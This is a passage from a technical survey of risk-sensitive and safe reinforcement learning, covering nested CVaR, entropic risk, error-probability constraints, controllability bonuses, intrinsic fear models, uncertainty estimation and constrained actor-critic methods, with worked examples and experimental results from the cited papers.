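where each ρ is the CVaR given what the agent knows at that step. This nested CVaR is time-consistent, and the agent can calculate it backwards one step at a time, much like ordinary action values. In the example, it prefers the sure 3 after an accident, and it already plans to take it at the start.

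The drawback of nesting is extra caution, which builds up over time. Nested CVaR values the plan to gamble at −65, the average of the worst 1% of episodes, although the designer specified 10%. With more random steps, the same 10% level can focus on far rarer outcomes. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an example in which an agent using nested CVaR at 10% accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5. Delage describes a trade-off between measures of the total return, which are easy to interpret but can be inconsistent, and nested measures, which are consistent but can be hard to interpret.

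A designer who needs to limit how badly whole episodes can go should probably track the running total, because a nested measure at the 10% level does not correspond to any fixed share of episodes. But the nested measure is easier to learn. Mihatsch and Neuneier's method also applies its weights at every step, so its risk aversion accumulates in the same way.

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) instead starts from a chosen policy and, under certain assumptions, constructs step-by-step risk measures that make that policy time-consistent. In the accident example, using the plain average after an accident would justify the plan to gamble. Such a construction can explain a policy's later choices, but it doesn't show that the policy was sensible.

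Entropic risk avoids the problem if γ is 1. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so applying the measure at every step with the same β gives exactly the entropic value of the total return. With γ below 1, β has to be multiplied by γ at each step, so the best action in a state can depend on how much time has passed.

### Exponential utility as a pessimistic model

Entropic risk is also a form of worst-case planning. Let p be the agent's model of the world and q any alternative model. For negative β,

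(1/β) log E_p[exp(βR)] = min over q of ( E_q[R] + KL(q‖p) / |β| ),

where KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of log(q/p). It is zero if the models are identical and grows as they move apart. An imaginary opponent picks the model that is worst for the agent, but pays a penalty for departing from the agent's own model.

For the gamble at β = −0.05, the opponent raises the probability of a loss from 5% to 93%. This lowers the average return to −92, and adding the penalty of 50 gives the entropic value of −42. A β closer to zero increases the penalty for a given change in the probabilities, so the opponent changes them less. García and Fernández credit Osogami, and Moldovan and Abbeel, with showing in 2012 that maximising expected exponential utility in a sequential problem is equivalent to solving a robust problem.

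CVaR can be interpreted similarly, except that the opponent faces a hard limit instead of a penalty. At the 10% level, the opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most ten. It raises the chance of a loss from 5% to 50%, and the average becomes −45. The gamble is therefore guaranteed to average at least −45 even if the agent's estimate of the loss's probability is ten times too low. A measure of chance thus protects against some errors in the model, but not against an outcome to which the model gives zero probability.

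*Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) uses this link to train agents. Direct estimates are difficult because the logarithm of an average from a few samples is biased, and exponential updates can be unstable. The algorithm therefore learns a model of the environment and a second, distorted copy. It alternates between distorting the copy, with a penalty for the distortion, and improving the policy on experience generated from the copy. When β is negative, the distorted model is pessimistic. Granados and colleagues point out that many methods that treat reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference effectively use only a positive β, so their agents plan as if they will be lucky.

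### Q-learning for entropic measures

Entropic risk can also be learned without a model. García and Fernández wrote in 2015 that the exponential criterion did not lend itself easily to Q-learning, with work by Borkar as an exception. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for tasks without discounting. They use a positive β for caution, so with the sign reversed their update is

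Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η × (1 − exp(βδ)),

where δ is the TD error and η the step size. At β = −0.05, an outcome 20 points better than predicted raises the entry by 0.63η, and one 20 points worse lowers it by 1.72η. An outcome 100 points worse lowers it by 147η. On average the corrections cancel at the entropic value.

Without discounting, the entropic value can be minus infinity even if the average return is finite. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode has a 10% chance of ending after each step. The average return is −10. But if β is below about −0.105, the exponential weight on long episodes grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the entropic value is minus infinity. Su and colleagues' algorithm therefore checks whether each TD error stays within set bounds, and outputs minus infinity if it doesn't. They prove that the action values converge to the optimal ones if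 the errors stay within the bounds, the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

They also use the algorithm for entropic value at risk, or EVaR, which is coherent and replaces β with a probability level:

EVaR(R) = max over β < 0 of ( entropic risk of R at β − log(1/α) / |β| ).

The agent solves the entropic problem for a finite list of β values and keeps the policy with the highest score. Because β then stays fixed, the agent can follow one fixed rule per state and needs no running total. At the 10% level, the gamble has an EVaR of −87 and a CVaR of −45, so EVaR isn't always the close approximation to CVaR that Su and colleagues describe.

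The experiments used a gambling task and a cliff grid where the intended move succeeds 91% of the time. At a level of 20%, the difference between the method's result and a solution calculated with full knowledge of the probabilities fell to about zero after roughly 20,000 samples. On the cliff grid, where reaching the goal earns a reward of 2, the policy for that level returned 1.92 on average. Both tasks are small, with a separate table entry for each action, and the proof does not cover neural networks.

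### When the return does not record the harm

All these measures depend on the return, so they reflect harm only if it changes the return. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, show the problem on a six-by-six grid. The 11 squares along the left and bottom edges are error states, which end the episode. One goal is beside the error states and the other is in the far corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and 21% of its moves go in a wrong direction. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

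Every policy has the same worst case, a return of 0. A policy that enters an error state as fast as possible has a very predictable return, and Geibel and Wysotzki also found that the variance of this return is no higher than that of a policy that heads for a goal as fast as possible.

Suppose that from some square, one policy reaches a goal with probability 0.9, for a discounted return of 0.8, and otherwise enters an error state, for a return of 0. Another policy always enters an error state. The variance of the return is 0.058 for the first policy and zero for the second, so a variance penalty with k above 12.5 favours the second policy. CVaR at 10% is 0 for both. CVaR at 20% is 0.4 for the first policy and 0 for the second, and entropic risk also ranks the first higher, but only because that policy reaches the goal more often. All these scores would be unchanged if the error states were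 harmless dead ends.

A large negative reward for errors would make the danger visible. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer would still not know how likely an error was, and that it seems wrong to put a price on, for example, an explosion that could kill people. They instead define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state:

ρ(s) = P(the agent enters an error state, starting from s).

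The agent can learn this with a second table. It records a cost of 1 when an episode ends in an error and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so the expected total cost is exactly the probability of an error. Write Q_err(s,a) for that probability after action a. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

ξ × Q(s,a) − Q_err(s,a).

The weight ξ starts at zero, so the agent first learns the policy with the lowest risk. The agent then increases ξ in small steps until the risk in some state exceeds a limit the designer has set. If both tables use the same discount factor, a weight of ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ for each error, so adjusting ξ amounts to searching for a suitable penalty.

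With the limit at 13%, the lowest-risk policy kept all 25 ordinary squares within it and had an average value of 0.442. The highest-value policy averaged 0.460, only about 4% more, but exceeded the limit on two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the two that stayed within the limit everywhere.

In a second experiment, a controller sets the outflow of a tank over 16 steps while the inflow varies randomly. The reward penalises only departures from an outflow of 0.8, but the tank level also has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Geibel and Wysotzki ran Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm with several values of κ, and each time it learned to keep the outflow at 0.8. This policy always gets the best possible return, 0, so its return has no variance and no bad tail, even if the tank level leaves the required range.

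With a permitted violation probability of 10%, Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm had a total squared deviation of 0.020 from the desired outflow, compared with 0.048 for an earlier analytical method. Much of that advantage came from reacting to the tank level. When their controller had to fix all its outflows in advance, as the earlier method did, its deviation was 0.062.

The probability of an error also has drawbacks as a risk measure. The designer has to list the error states, and a scratch counts as much as an explosion if both are on the list. The learning algorithm is a heuristic and may oscillate between policies instead of settling on the best one within the limit.

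## Risk signals that steer exploration during learning

Geibel and Wysotzki's agent keeps the probability of an error in a separate table and combines it with the action values only when it chooses an action. Several exploration methods have the same structure. The agent learns ordinary action values and picks actions by a score such as

Q(s,a) + ω × B(s,a),

where B is lower for actions that look dangerous and the weight ω sets how much this counts.

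Law favours this structure partly because an action can be good in the long run but fatal in the short run, so the agent needs information about both. The structure also leaves the action values undistorted, unlike Mihatsch and Neuneier's weights on the TD errors. The designer can change ω, like Malfaz and Salichs's daring factor, without retraining the agent.

The drawback is that B usually describes only the next step or two. A distant fall lowers the action values of earlier moves but usually does not change the bonus for those moves, so an agent may walk up to the ice before the bonus has any effect. Intrinsic fear, a method for agents that use neural networks, instead subtracts a penalty for danger from the learning target. Earlier moves then lose value too, but the action values no longer equal expected returns.

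### Entropy plus expected loss

Law computes risk from a model of the environment, which the agent either has from the start or builds by counting where each action leads. The measure is

Risk(s,a) = m × H(s,a) − (1 − m) × E[r | s,a] / max over b of |E[r | s,b]|.

H(s,a) is the entropy of the next state, so it is zero if the action has only one possible result. The other part is the expected immediate reward, divided by the largest absolute expected reward of any action in that state so that it lies between −1 and 1. The weight m, which Law writes as λ, balances the two.

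Suppose a step along an icy edge carries the agent onward nine times in ten, with a reward of 0, and over the cliff one time in ten, with a reward of −1. The step has an entropy of 0.33 and an expected reward of −0.1. Jumping off the cliff has zero entropy, because the result is certain, and an expected reward of −1. With m at 0.5, the icy step has a risk of 0.21 and the jump a risk of 0.50. But if m is above about 0.73, the jump has the lower risk, because entropy measures only how unpredictable the result is.

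Law tested the effect of m on a grid where moves were reliable except in one slippery region. The learned path stayed far from that region when m was 1 and passed much closer when m was 0. An agent using ordinary Boltzmann action selection went straight through the region.

The agent combines risk and value in a risk-adjusted utility,

U(s,a) = p × (1 − Risk(s,a)) + (1 − p) × Q(s,a),

and uses U instead of Q in the Boltzmann formula. The caution weight p runs from 0, which gives ordinary Boltzmann choice, to 1, where only risk matters.

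The risk term can help before the agent has learned any values. Suppose all action values are still zero, p is 0.6, the temperature is 0.05, and one of two actions has a risk 0.3 higher than the other. With ordinary Boltzmann selection, the agent picks both actions equally often. With the risk term, it picks the riskier one about once in 38 choices, if its model is right.

A higher p also makes the agent's choices more random. If two actions are equally risky, their utilities differ by only 1 − p times the difference in Q, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 1 − p. With p at 0.6, the agent chooses between them as an ordinary agent would at a temperature of 0.125. The smaller weight on Q must also be why bad actions became more likely than they should be, as Law noticed. Law attributed this to the safety term being positive even for risky actions, but adding the same amount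 to every action's score leaves Boltzmann choice unchanged.

The influence of the risk term also depends on the scale of the rewards. Law's rewards lie between −1 and 1, like the risk term. On the earlier cliff grid, where a fall loses more than 100 points, a risk difference of a point or two would hardly affect the choice.

### Two cliff worlds

Law ran the experiments on two grids of 20 by 20 squares, one with the cliff close to the agent's route and one with it far away. A move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise carried the agent to a square next to the intended one. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, and either outcome ended the episode. Law averaged the results over 20 runs of 100 episodes each. The agents used a version of the risk measure that looks two steps ahead, with m set to 0.5.

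The most cautious agent, with p at 1, did badly. It had no reason to head for a distant goal, so it wandered for an average of about 40,000 steps per episode, and about 70% of its training episodes ended when it slipped over the edge. It still learned a fairly good policy for reaching the goal, probably because its long episodes gave it so much data.

Intermediate values of p worked best. When Law gave the agent the true model, the agent earned more than an ordinary Boltzmann agent from the first episodes, because it could avoid the cliff without first falling off it. When the agent had to learn the model, it needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score. Its model was least accurate when p was 0, because the agent fell early and saw little of the grid, and when p was 1, because it kept returning to the same squares.

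With a learned model and a nearby cliff, the risk measure helped Q-learning agents but could leave Sarsa agents with a worse policy than ordinary Boltzmann agents. With a distant cliff, it helped in every case. Law also compared the measure, with p at 0.6, against bonuses for squares visited rarely or not recently. The risk measure gave higher scores in training and testing, except for Sarsa with a learned model and a nearby cliff. That exception matters because a real agent in danger would usually be close to harm and lack a reliable model.

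Law raises a further objection. If a cliff lies between the agent and its only source of food, a cautious agent stays on the safe side and starves. Yellow-eyed juncos adjust how much risk they take to their need for food. Researchers offered the birds a choice between three seeds for certain and an even chance of six or none. The birds took the certain option at 19°C, when three seeds were enough to live on, but gambled at 1°C, when three were too few. Law suggests varying p with the circumstances in a similar way but did not test this.

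### Controllability

Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, avoid the need for a model. They reason that an agent that wants to stay safe should prefer actions whose effects it can predict, and that its TD errors already show how well it predicts them. They define the controllability of an action as minus the average size of its TD error δ:

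C(s,a) = −E[ |δ| ].

After each move the agent updates its estimate by

C(s,a) ← C(s,a) − α′ × ( |δ| + C(s,a) ),

where α′ is a small learning rate. It then picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ω × C(s,a), apart from occasional random moves. The agent has already computed δ to update Q, so the extra work is small. Gehring and Precup use the absolute error rather than the standard deviation because a few extreme errors distort it less.

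They first tested the idea on an 18-by-18 grid with several slippery patches. An ordinary move earned a reward of −1, while a move out of a slippery square earned a random reward drawn uniformly between −12 and 10. The average of that random reward is also −1, so an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to avoid the patches. But its average distance from the mean is 5.5, so controllability there should settle near −5.5, compared with about zero elsewhere.

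This keeps the agent off the ice because stepping onto it also produces TD errors, which lower that step's controllability. The random reward comes only when the agent leaves a slippery square, and all four actions there are equally unpredictable. The step onto the ice has a fixed reward, so its TD error would be zero if the value estimates were exact. But they are never exact on the ice, because each random reward changes them. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, an estimate there would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1.5.

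In 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes, Gehring and Precup found that the agent with the bonus learned faster than plain Sarsa and that its returns varied less. Moderate values of ω gave the most stable results. In another test, the agent could choose between two equally long paths, but many positions looked identical to it. The bonus helped it settle sooner on the path with a recognisable landmark. A very large ω slowed learning because the agent explored too little.

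The hardest test was a simulated helicopter that had to hover at one point in random winds. The agent received 12 measurements of position and motion and chose among 256 combinations of rotor settings. Earlier crashes brought larger penalties. Gehring and Precup tuned the learning rate for the agent without the bonus and used the same rate for the others, which if anything favoured the baseline. Over 50 runs, both agents with a positive ω flew significantly longer than the baseline. With ω at 50, flight times rose fastest at first, but the agent became too cautious and settled on a suboptimal policy. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω over time, but they kept it fixed in their experiments.

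They attribute the faster learning to two features of the task. One wrong action can crash the helicopter, while staying in the air takes many right ones, so an agent that survives collects more experience. The same situations also recur, so the agent can postpone a doubtful action, which it could not do if it had only one chance to try it.

### Danger or unfinished learning

A large TD error can mean that an action's results are random or that the agent hasn't learned its value yet. Gehring and Precup acknowledge that controllability mixes the two. As the values improve, the part due to poor estimates shrinks until only the environment's randomness remains. Therefore, early in training, the bonus mostly favours familiar actions, whether or not they are safe.

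In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) use the same quantity with the opposite sign. They treat a large TD error as a sign that there is still something to learn, and train a separate exploration policy to maximize it. They tested the method on eight simulated tasks, each with three kinds of reward. A standard deep learning agent performed about as well with the method as without it when rewards guided every step, and much better with it when every action was penalized and only reaching the goal brought a reward. They did not test safety, and they warn that random rewards could trap the exploration policy.

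Another way to separate the two meanings is to compare several value functions. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) computes the TD error of the same transition under several sampled value functions and uses the standard deviation of these errors as an exploration bonus. The random part of the reward is the same in every error, so it doesn't affect the standard deviation. The bonus therefore reflects how much the value estimates differ, which more data should reduce.

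Neither signal, however, measures danger:

| Case | Size of TD error | Spread across value functions | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain fall, fully learned | about 0 | low | yes |
| Icy edge, fully learned | stays high | low | yes |
| Random prize, fully learned | stays high | low | no |
| Harmless square, rarely visited | high, then falls | high, then falls | no |
| Action never tried | none recorded | high | unknown |

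A fall that is certain to happen counts as perfectly controllable, and only its low action value deters the agent. A random prize counts as uncontrollable because the formula ignores the sign of the error. If the controllability table starts at zero, an untried action has the best possible score. The bonus therefore works as a safety signal where unpredictability and harm occur together, as they do for a helicopter in the wind.

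### Controllability as a penalty on the policy

*Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021) applies controllability to agents that choose among options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps. It defines controllability as minus the variance of the TD error and adds this term, weighted by ψ, to the objective that the policy maximises. The penalty is used only to update the policy, so the agent still learns ordinary values. It is based on the TD error at the start of an episode, so ice far from the start affects it only by making the value estimates fluctuate, much as on Gehring and Precup's grid.

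Jain and colleagues placed a patch of frozen squares in one hallway of a grid of four connected rooms. Rewards on the patch averaged zero, as elsewhere, but had a standard deviation of 15. Without the penalty, the agent used both hallways about equally. With the penalty weight ψ set to 0.1, it mostly took the hallway without the patch, and its returns varied less.

They also trained agents on three Atari games. The table gives average scores over 100 games after training.

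| Game | No penalty | Best result with a penalty | ψ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,285 | 2,711 (ψ = 0.10) | 2,290 |
| Amidar | 761 | 925 (ψ = 0.10) | 459 |
| Q*bert | 16,881 | 17,642 (ψ = 0.05) | 298 |

The gains are somewhat overstated because Jain and colleagues chose the best of four weights for each game. The losses are clearer, since a weight five times the best one eliminated almost the entire score in the third game. No single weight was best in all three games. When trials are dangerous, designers usually can't test several weights first, so they could easily pick one that is much too large.

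### Intrinsic fear

The methods described so far assume that an agent remembers the harm it has met. This holds when the agent keeps its action values in a table, but an agent that approximates them with a neural network can forget, as *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) shows. A deep Q-learning agent trains its network on a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, new catastrophes become rare and the old ones drop out of the store. The network then stops giving catastrophic states low values, and the agent returns to them. A large penalty doesn't solve this, because it drops out of the store along with the experience.

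Lipton and colleagues add a second network, the fear model, whose output F(s) lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to be the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within k steps. They call k the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent saves the last k states in a danger store, which it never empties. It saves states that were followed by at least k uneventful steps in a safe store. It then trains the fear model on equal numbers of examples from both, and changes the Q-learning target to

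r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − λ × F(s′).

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues raise it gradually from zero, which made training more stable.

Because of the equal sampling, F measures how dangerous a state is compared with the average, rather than the true probability of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe follows 0.1% of all the agent's state visits and 1% of its visits to one particular state. After training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, an accurate fear model would give that state a score of about 0.91. The rarer catastrophes are, the more F exaggerates their probability. Overestimating danger is safer than underestimating it, but it makes λ hard to interpret.

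The simplest test was a game on a hill. The player moves left or right by 0.01 with some random noise, earns a reward equal to its position between 0 and 1, and dies if it goes past either end. A good policy is to climb and turn back before the edge. The ordinary deep Q-learning agent soon learned this, but with further training it began always moving right and kept dying. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every fearful agent stopped dying within 14 episodes.

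In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, performance depended on the fear radius. With a small radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model gave a warning only for the last five moves before the pole fell, too late to recover. A radius of 20 gave the agent time to react. Lipton and colleagues also showed the ordinary network more of its past catastrophes, but this did not help.

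They then tested the method on three Atari games with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored higher and died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent earned no reward in the time allowed, while the fearful one learned quickly. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the fearful agent scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it learned to trade lives for points. An agent that is only penalized for danger will still accept it if the reward is high enough.

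### How much return fear can cost

Because fear changes the learning target, the agent may learn a policy that isn't the best one for the original task. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is perfect, and the best policy spends at most a fraction f of its time in danger states. The policy that is optimal with the penalty then earns an average reward per step that is at most

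λ × f

below the best.

The proof has three steps. Fear penalties lower the score of the policy that is best without them by at most λf. When penalties count, the policy that is optimal with them scores at least as well as that policy. Removing the penalties can only raise the penalty-optimal policy's score.

If f is 1%, the loss per step is at most 0.005 with a fear factor of 0.5, and at most 0.4 with a fear factor of 40, as on the hill. With the larger factor, the limit reaches 1, the whole range of possible rewards, when f is 2.5%, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The theorem is therefore reassuring only where good performance doesn't require working close to danger. Lipton and colleagues mention one case where it does, a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave right up to the point where it cuts the customer.

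They also prove that the extra loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Both results concern the return of the final policy and do not limit how many catastrophes happen during training. The agent needs some catastrophes to train its fear model.

### Later fear signals

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, return to separate values for reward and harm. Their agent learns the expected cost of each action and must keep the total below a limit. They compared these estimates with averages over 1,000 episodes and found that such agents consistently underestimate cost. The cause is the same selection effect that makes ordinary Q-learning overestimate reward, except that the agent looks for the lowest cost estimate rather than the highest reward estimate.

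Their remedy is to store unsafe states in a memory, compare the agent's current state with the most similar of them, and add an intrinsic cost that grows with the similarity. The weight on this cost rises when the agent seems to underestimate harm and falls when it overestimates harm. In their experiments, the method greatly reduced violations of the cost limit during training, with rewards comparable to those of other methods. But the memory holds only unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited, whereas Lipton and colleagues keep every danger state. An agent that has avoided a hazard for a while could therefore lose its record of that hazard.

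A fear model can also learn from examples that someone else provides. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 38 short image sequences that approach a deadly spot and 38 that don't. The agent then received a penalty whenever the similarity between its recent views and the dangerous sequences exceeded a threshold. The task was a simulated walk in which death ended the episode without any penalty from the environment.

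An ordinary agent survived for an average of 115 steps out of a maximum of 150. Fearful agents survived for 129 with a low threshold, 135 with a middle one and 108 with a high one, but they almost never reached the goal. Their average task reward was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for earlier methods that start from a known good policy. An older version that compared single images survived for only 61 steps. Its penalty was almost always on, so the agent could reduce its total penalty by dying early. A fear signal that doesn't distinguish danger from ordinary surroundings can therefore drive an agent towards harm.

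*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system for cars that have already learned to drive. A group of neural networks predicts the next state and the probability of a safety violation. Fear is a weighted sum of that probability and the networks' uncertainty, and it reduces the learning target, as in Lipton and colleagues' method. If fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, and the car learns from what the expert does. The threshold drops when recent predictions have been wrong, so the car hands over control sooner in unexpected situations. Griesbach and D'Eramo's method instead uses prediction error to attract the agent.

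Hu and colleagues tested the system in driving simulators, on recorded traffic and on a real mobile robot. They report fewer safety violations, with task performance comparable to strong baselines. They describe the uncertainty in their fear signal as epistemic, but they compute it by averaging the spread that each network predicts for the next state. That average mainly reflects randomness in traffic. It can stay high on a busy road the car has driven often, and low in an unfamiliar place where the networks make different predictions, each with little spread.

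## Cautious exploration in deep reinforcement learning

Efficient exploration conflicts with caution. An agent learns most by going where its predictions are least reliable, but a cautious agent avoids those places because it can't rule out that they are dangerous.

Distinguishing between the two kinds of uncertainty partly solves this problem. An agent can seek epistemic uncertainty, which experience removes, and avoid aleatoric uncertainty, which remains. It then stays off ice it knows to be slippery but is still drawn onto ice it has never tested. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) deals with predicting when a humanoid robot can no longer recover. Its exploration policy steers towards states with high epistemic uncertainty and avoids a state only when predicted failure is high and uncertainty is low, so it targets states that may be fatal. This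 suits finding out where recovery becomes impossible, but a physical robot that explored this way from the start would probably fall often.

Both rules require the agent to distinguish its own lack of knowledge from randomness in the environment. A tabular agent can count how often it has tried each action, but an agent that uses a neural network needs an indirect estimate of how much it doesn't know.

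### Separating ignorance from chance

Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, and measuring how much their predictions differ. This works because the predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. For aleatoric uncertainty, an obvious candidate is the spread of the return distribution that a single distributional network predicts.

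But that spread mixes the two. An untrained network outputs more or less arbitrary quantiles, and these can be far apart even if the action always has the same result. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with a pair of networks, A and B, that each predict the same list of quantiles:

epistemic variance = ½ × average over i of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²

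aleatoric variance = covariance over i of Aᵢ and Bᵢ.

Suppose an agent has never tried some action, and for three quantiles network A outputs 4, −6 and 2 while network B outputs −3, −1 and 4. The variance of A's quantiles alone is 18.7, which would make the action look like a gamble. But the covariance between the two networks' outputs is only 0.7, and the epistemic variance is 13. For a gamble the agent knows well, A might output −10, 0 and 10 and B might output −9, 0 and 9, which gives a covariance of 60 and an epistemic variance of 0.3. The method works because the two networks' errors are largely unrelated and cancel on average in the covariance, while real randomness affects both networks alike.

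Clements and colleagues acknowledge that the epistemic estimate shows whether the agent has often taken an action, but not whether it knows where the action eventually leads. Both networks learn from the same targets, which consist of the reward plus a prediction for the next state. If that prediction is wrong because the agent hardly knows what comes later, A and B can still agree on the wrong value. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts from supervised learning four other methods of estimating the two uncertainties, including ensembles. It reports that agents can use these methods to distinguish the two if the designer applies them carefully.

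Clements and colleagues built an agent, UA-DQN, that uses each estimate for a different purpose. For every action it computes

average return − λ × aleatoric standard deviation,

then draws a random number from a normal distribution centred on this score, with a variance proportional to the epistemic variance. The agent takes the action with the highest draw. An unfamiliar action's draws vary widely, so it sometimes wins and the agent tries it. A familiar gamble keeps its penalty however often the agent has tried it.

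UA-DQN was tested on a grid of two rows and five columns beside a cliff, where wind blows the agent off the ledge with probability 5%. The route along the ledge has an expected return of 4.8, and the safe route always returns 4. Over 30 training runs, an ε-greedy distributional agent fell most often, because it both preferred the ledge and made random moves. UA-DQN without the penalty still preferred the ledge but fell less. With the penalty's weight λ set to 0.5, UA-DQN learned to take the safe route, and the version that estimated uncertainty due to chance from the covariance fell least of all. A version that used the spread of a single network's quantiles overestimated this uncertainty, took longer to identify the safe route and fell more often in the meantime. Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty therefore led to more falls on this grid. Whether separating them also reduces harm in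 larger tasks is unclear, because the tests on five simplified Atari games used a λ of zero.

### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Robots usually need continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and agents for such tasks often combine an actor network, which chooses actions, with a critic network, which estimates their value. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the actor for acting randomly, which keeps it exploring. A safe variant, SAC-Lagrangian, adds a second critic for costs, such as collisions, and gives these costs a weight that rises while the expected cost is above a limit.

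*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão et al., 2021) shows with a small example why a limit on expected cost can be inadequate. An agent has two steps, and each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, which is allowed, but in 81% of episodes its actual cost is 2, which is above the limit.

Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic or WCSAC, limits the CVaR of the cost instead. Since a high cost is bad, CVaR at level α here means the average over the highest fraction α of costs. The cost critic predicts the mean and the variance of the total future cost, and the algorithm assumes that this cost follows a normal distribution. CVaR is then

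mean cost + c × standard deviation,

where c is about 0.2 for α = 0.9, 0.8 for α = 0.5 and 1.8 for α = 0.1. After each batch of experience, the actor shifts towards actions with a higher value of

Q(s,a) − λ × CVaR of cost,

plus the usual bonus for randomness. The safety weight λ rises if CVaR is above the limit and falls if it is below, so the designer chooses a limit in units of cost rather than a penalty.

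Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small robot had to reach a goal on a plane with hazardous areas, and each step inside a hazard added a cost of 1. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 15. The baselines were SAC without a cost limit, SAC-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which also limits expected cost. The table shows results from 300 test runs of the final policies in the version where the hazards stayed in place.

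| Agent | Average return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on average, but nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its runs. Only WCSAC with α = 0.1 brought the cost in the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return. Part of the improvement may have little to do with constraining the tail, because WCSAC with α = 0.9, which applies the limit to nearly the whole distribution, had twice the return of SAC-Lagrangian and less than a quarter of its tail cost. The experiment used three training runs per agent.

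The normal distribution fits rare accidents poorly. Suppose the cost is 100 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 22, so the normal formula gives a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.05, while the correct value is 100. More flexible distributions avoid this error but are still least reliable in the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that if the learned quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the estimated CVaR can be off by as much as δ/√α. For δ = 3, this bound is 9.5 at α = 0.1 and 30 at α = 0.01. One remedy is to lower the cost limit by that amount, which makes the agent more cautious when its critic is less accurate.

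WCSAC also doesn't estimate the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Its critic represents only the uncertainty due to chance, and its actor explores by acting randomly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment can't strictly obey the limit while exploring, and early in training the robot sometimes drove into a hazard and got stuck. Their plots show lower costs during training for smaller values of α, but they don't report total costs.

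### Cars that speed up as they learn

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) treats the agent's lack of knowledge as another source of danger. The agent learns to drive fast off-road, where the best policy comes close to crashing. It trains an ensemble of critics that each predict a distribution of returns, and pools these into a single distribution. The actor maximises the CVaR of the pooled distribution.

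Pooling makes the agent respond even when only one critic predicts a bad outcome. Suppose four of five critics predict that an action certainly returns 10, while the fifth predicts an even chance of 10 or −100. In the pooled distribution, −100 has a probability of 10%, so the CVaR at the 10% level is −100. Averaging the five critics' separate CVaRs would give −12. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling never gives a higher CVaR than this average. They also show a simulated drive in which, shortly before the car rolled over, only one critic predicted danger. The predicted average return was still good, but the CVaR had already dropped.

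The agent also limits its own actions, starting with a low range of speeds. The algorithm raises the upper limit in small steps as long as doing so increases the CVaR, which stays low for speeds at which the critics disagree or predict very uncertain returns. To strengthen this effect, training widens the predicted distributions for actions beyond the current limit. The car therefore gains experience at one speed before it tries the next, and it never seeks unfamiliar situations for their own sake.

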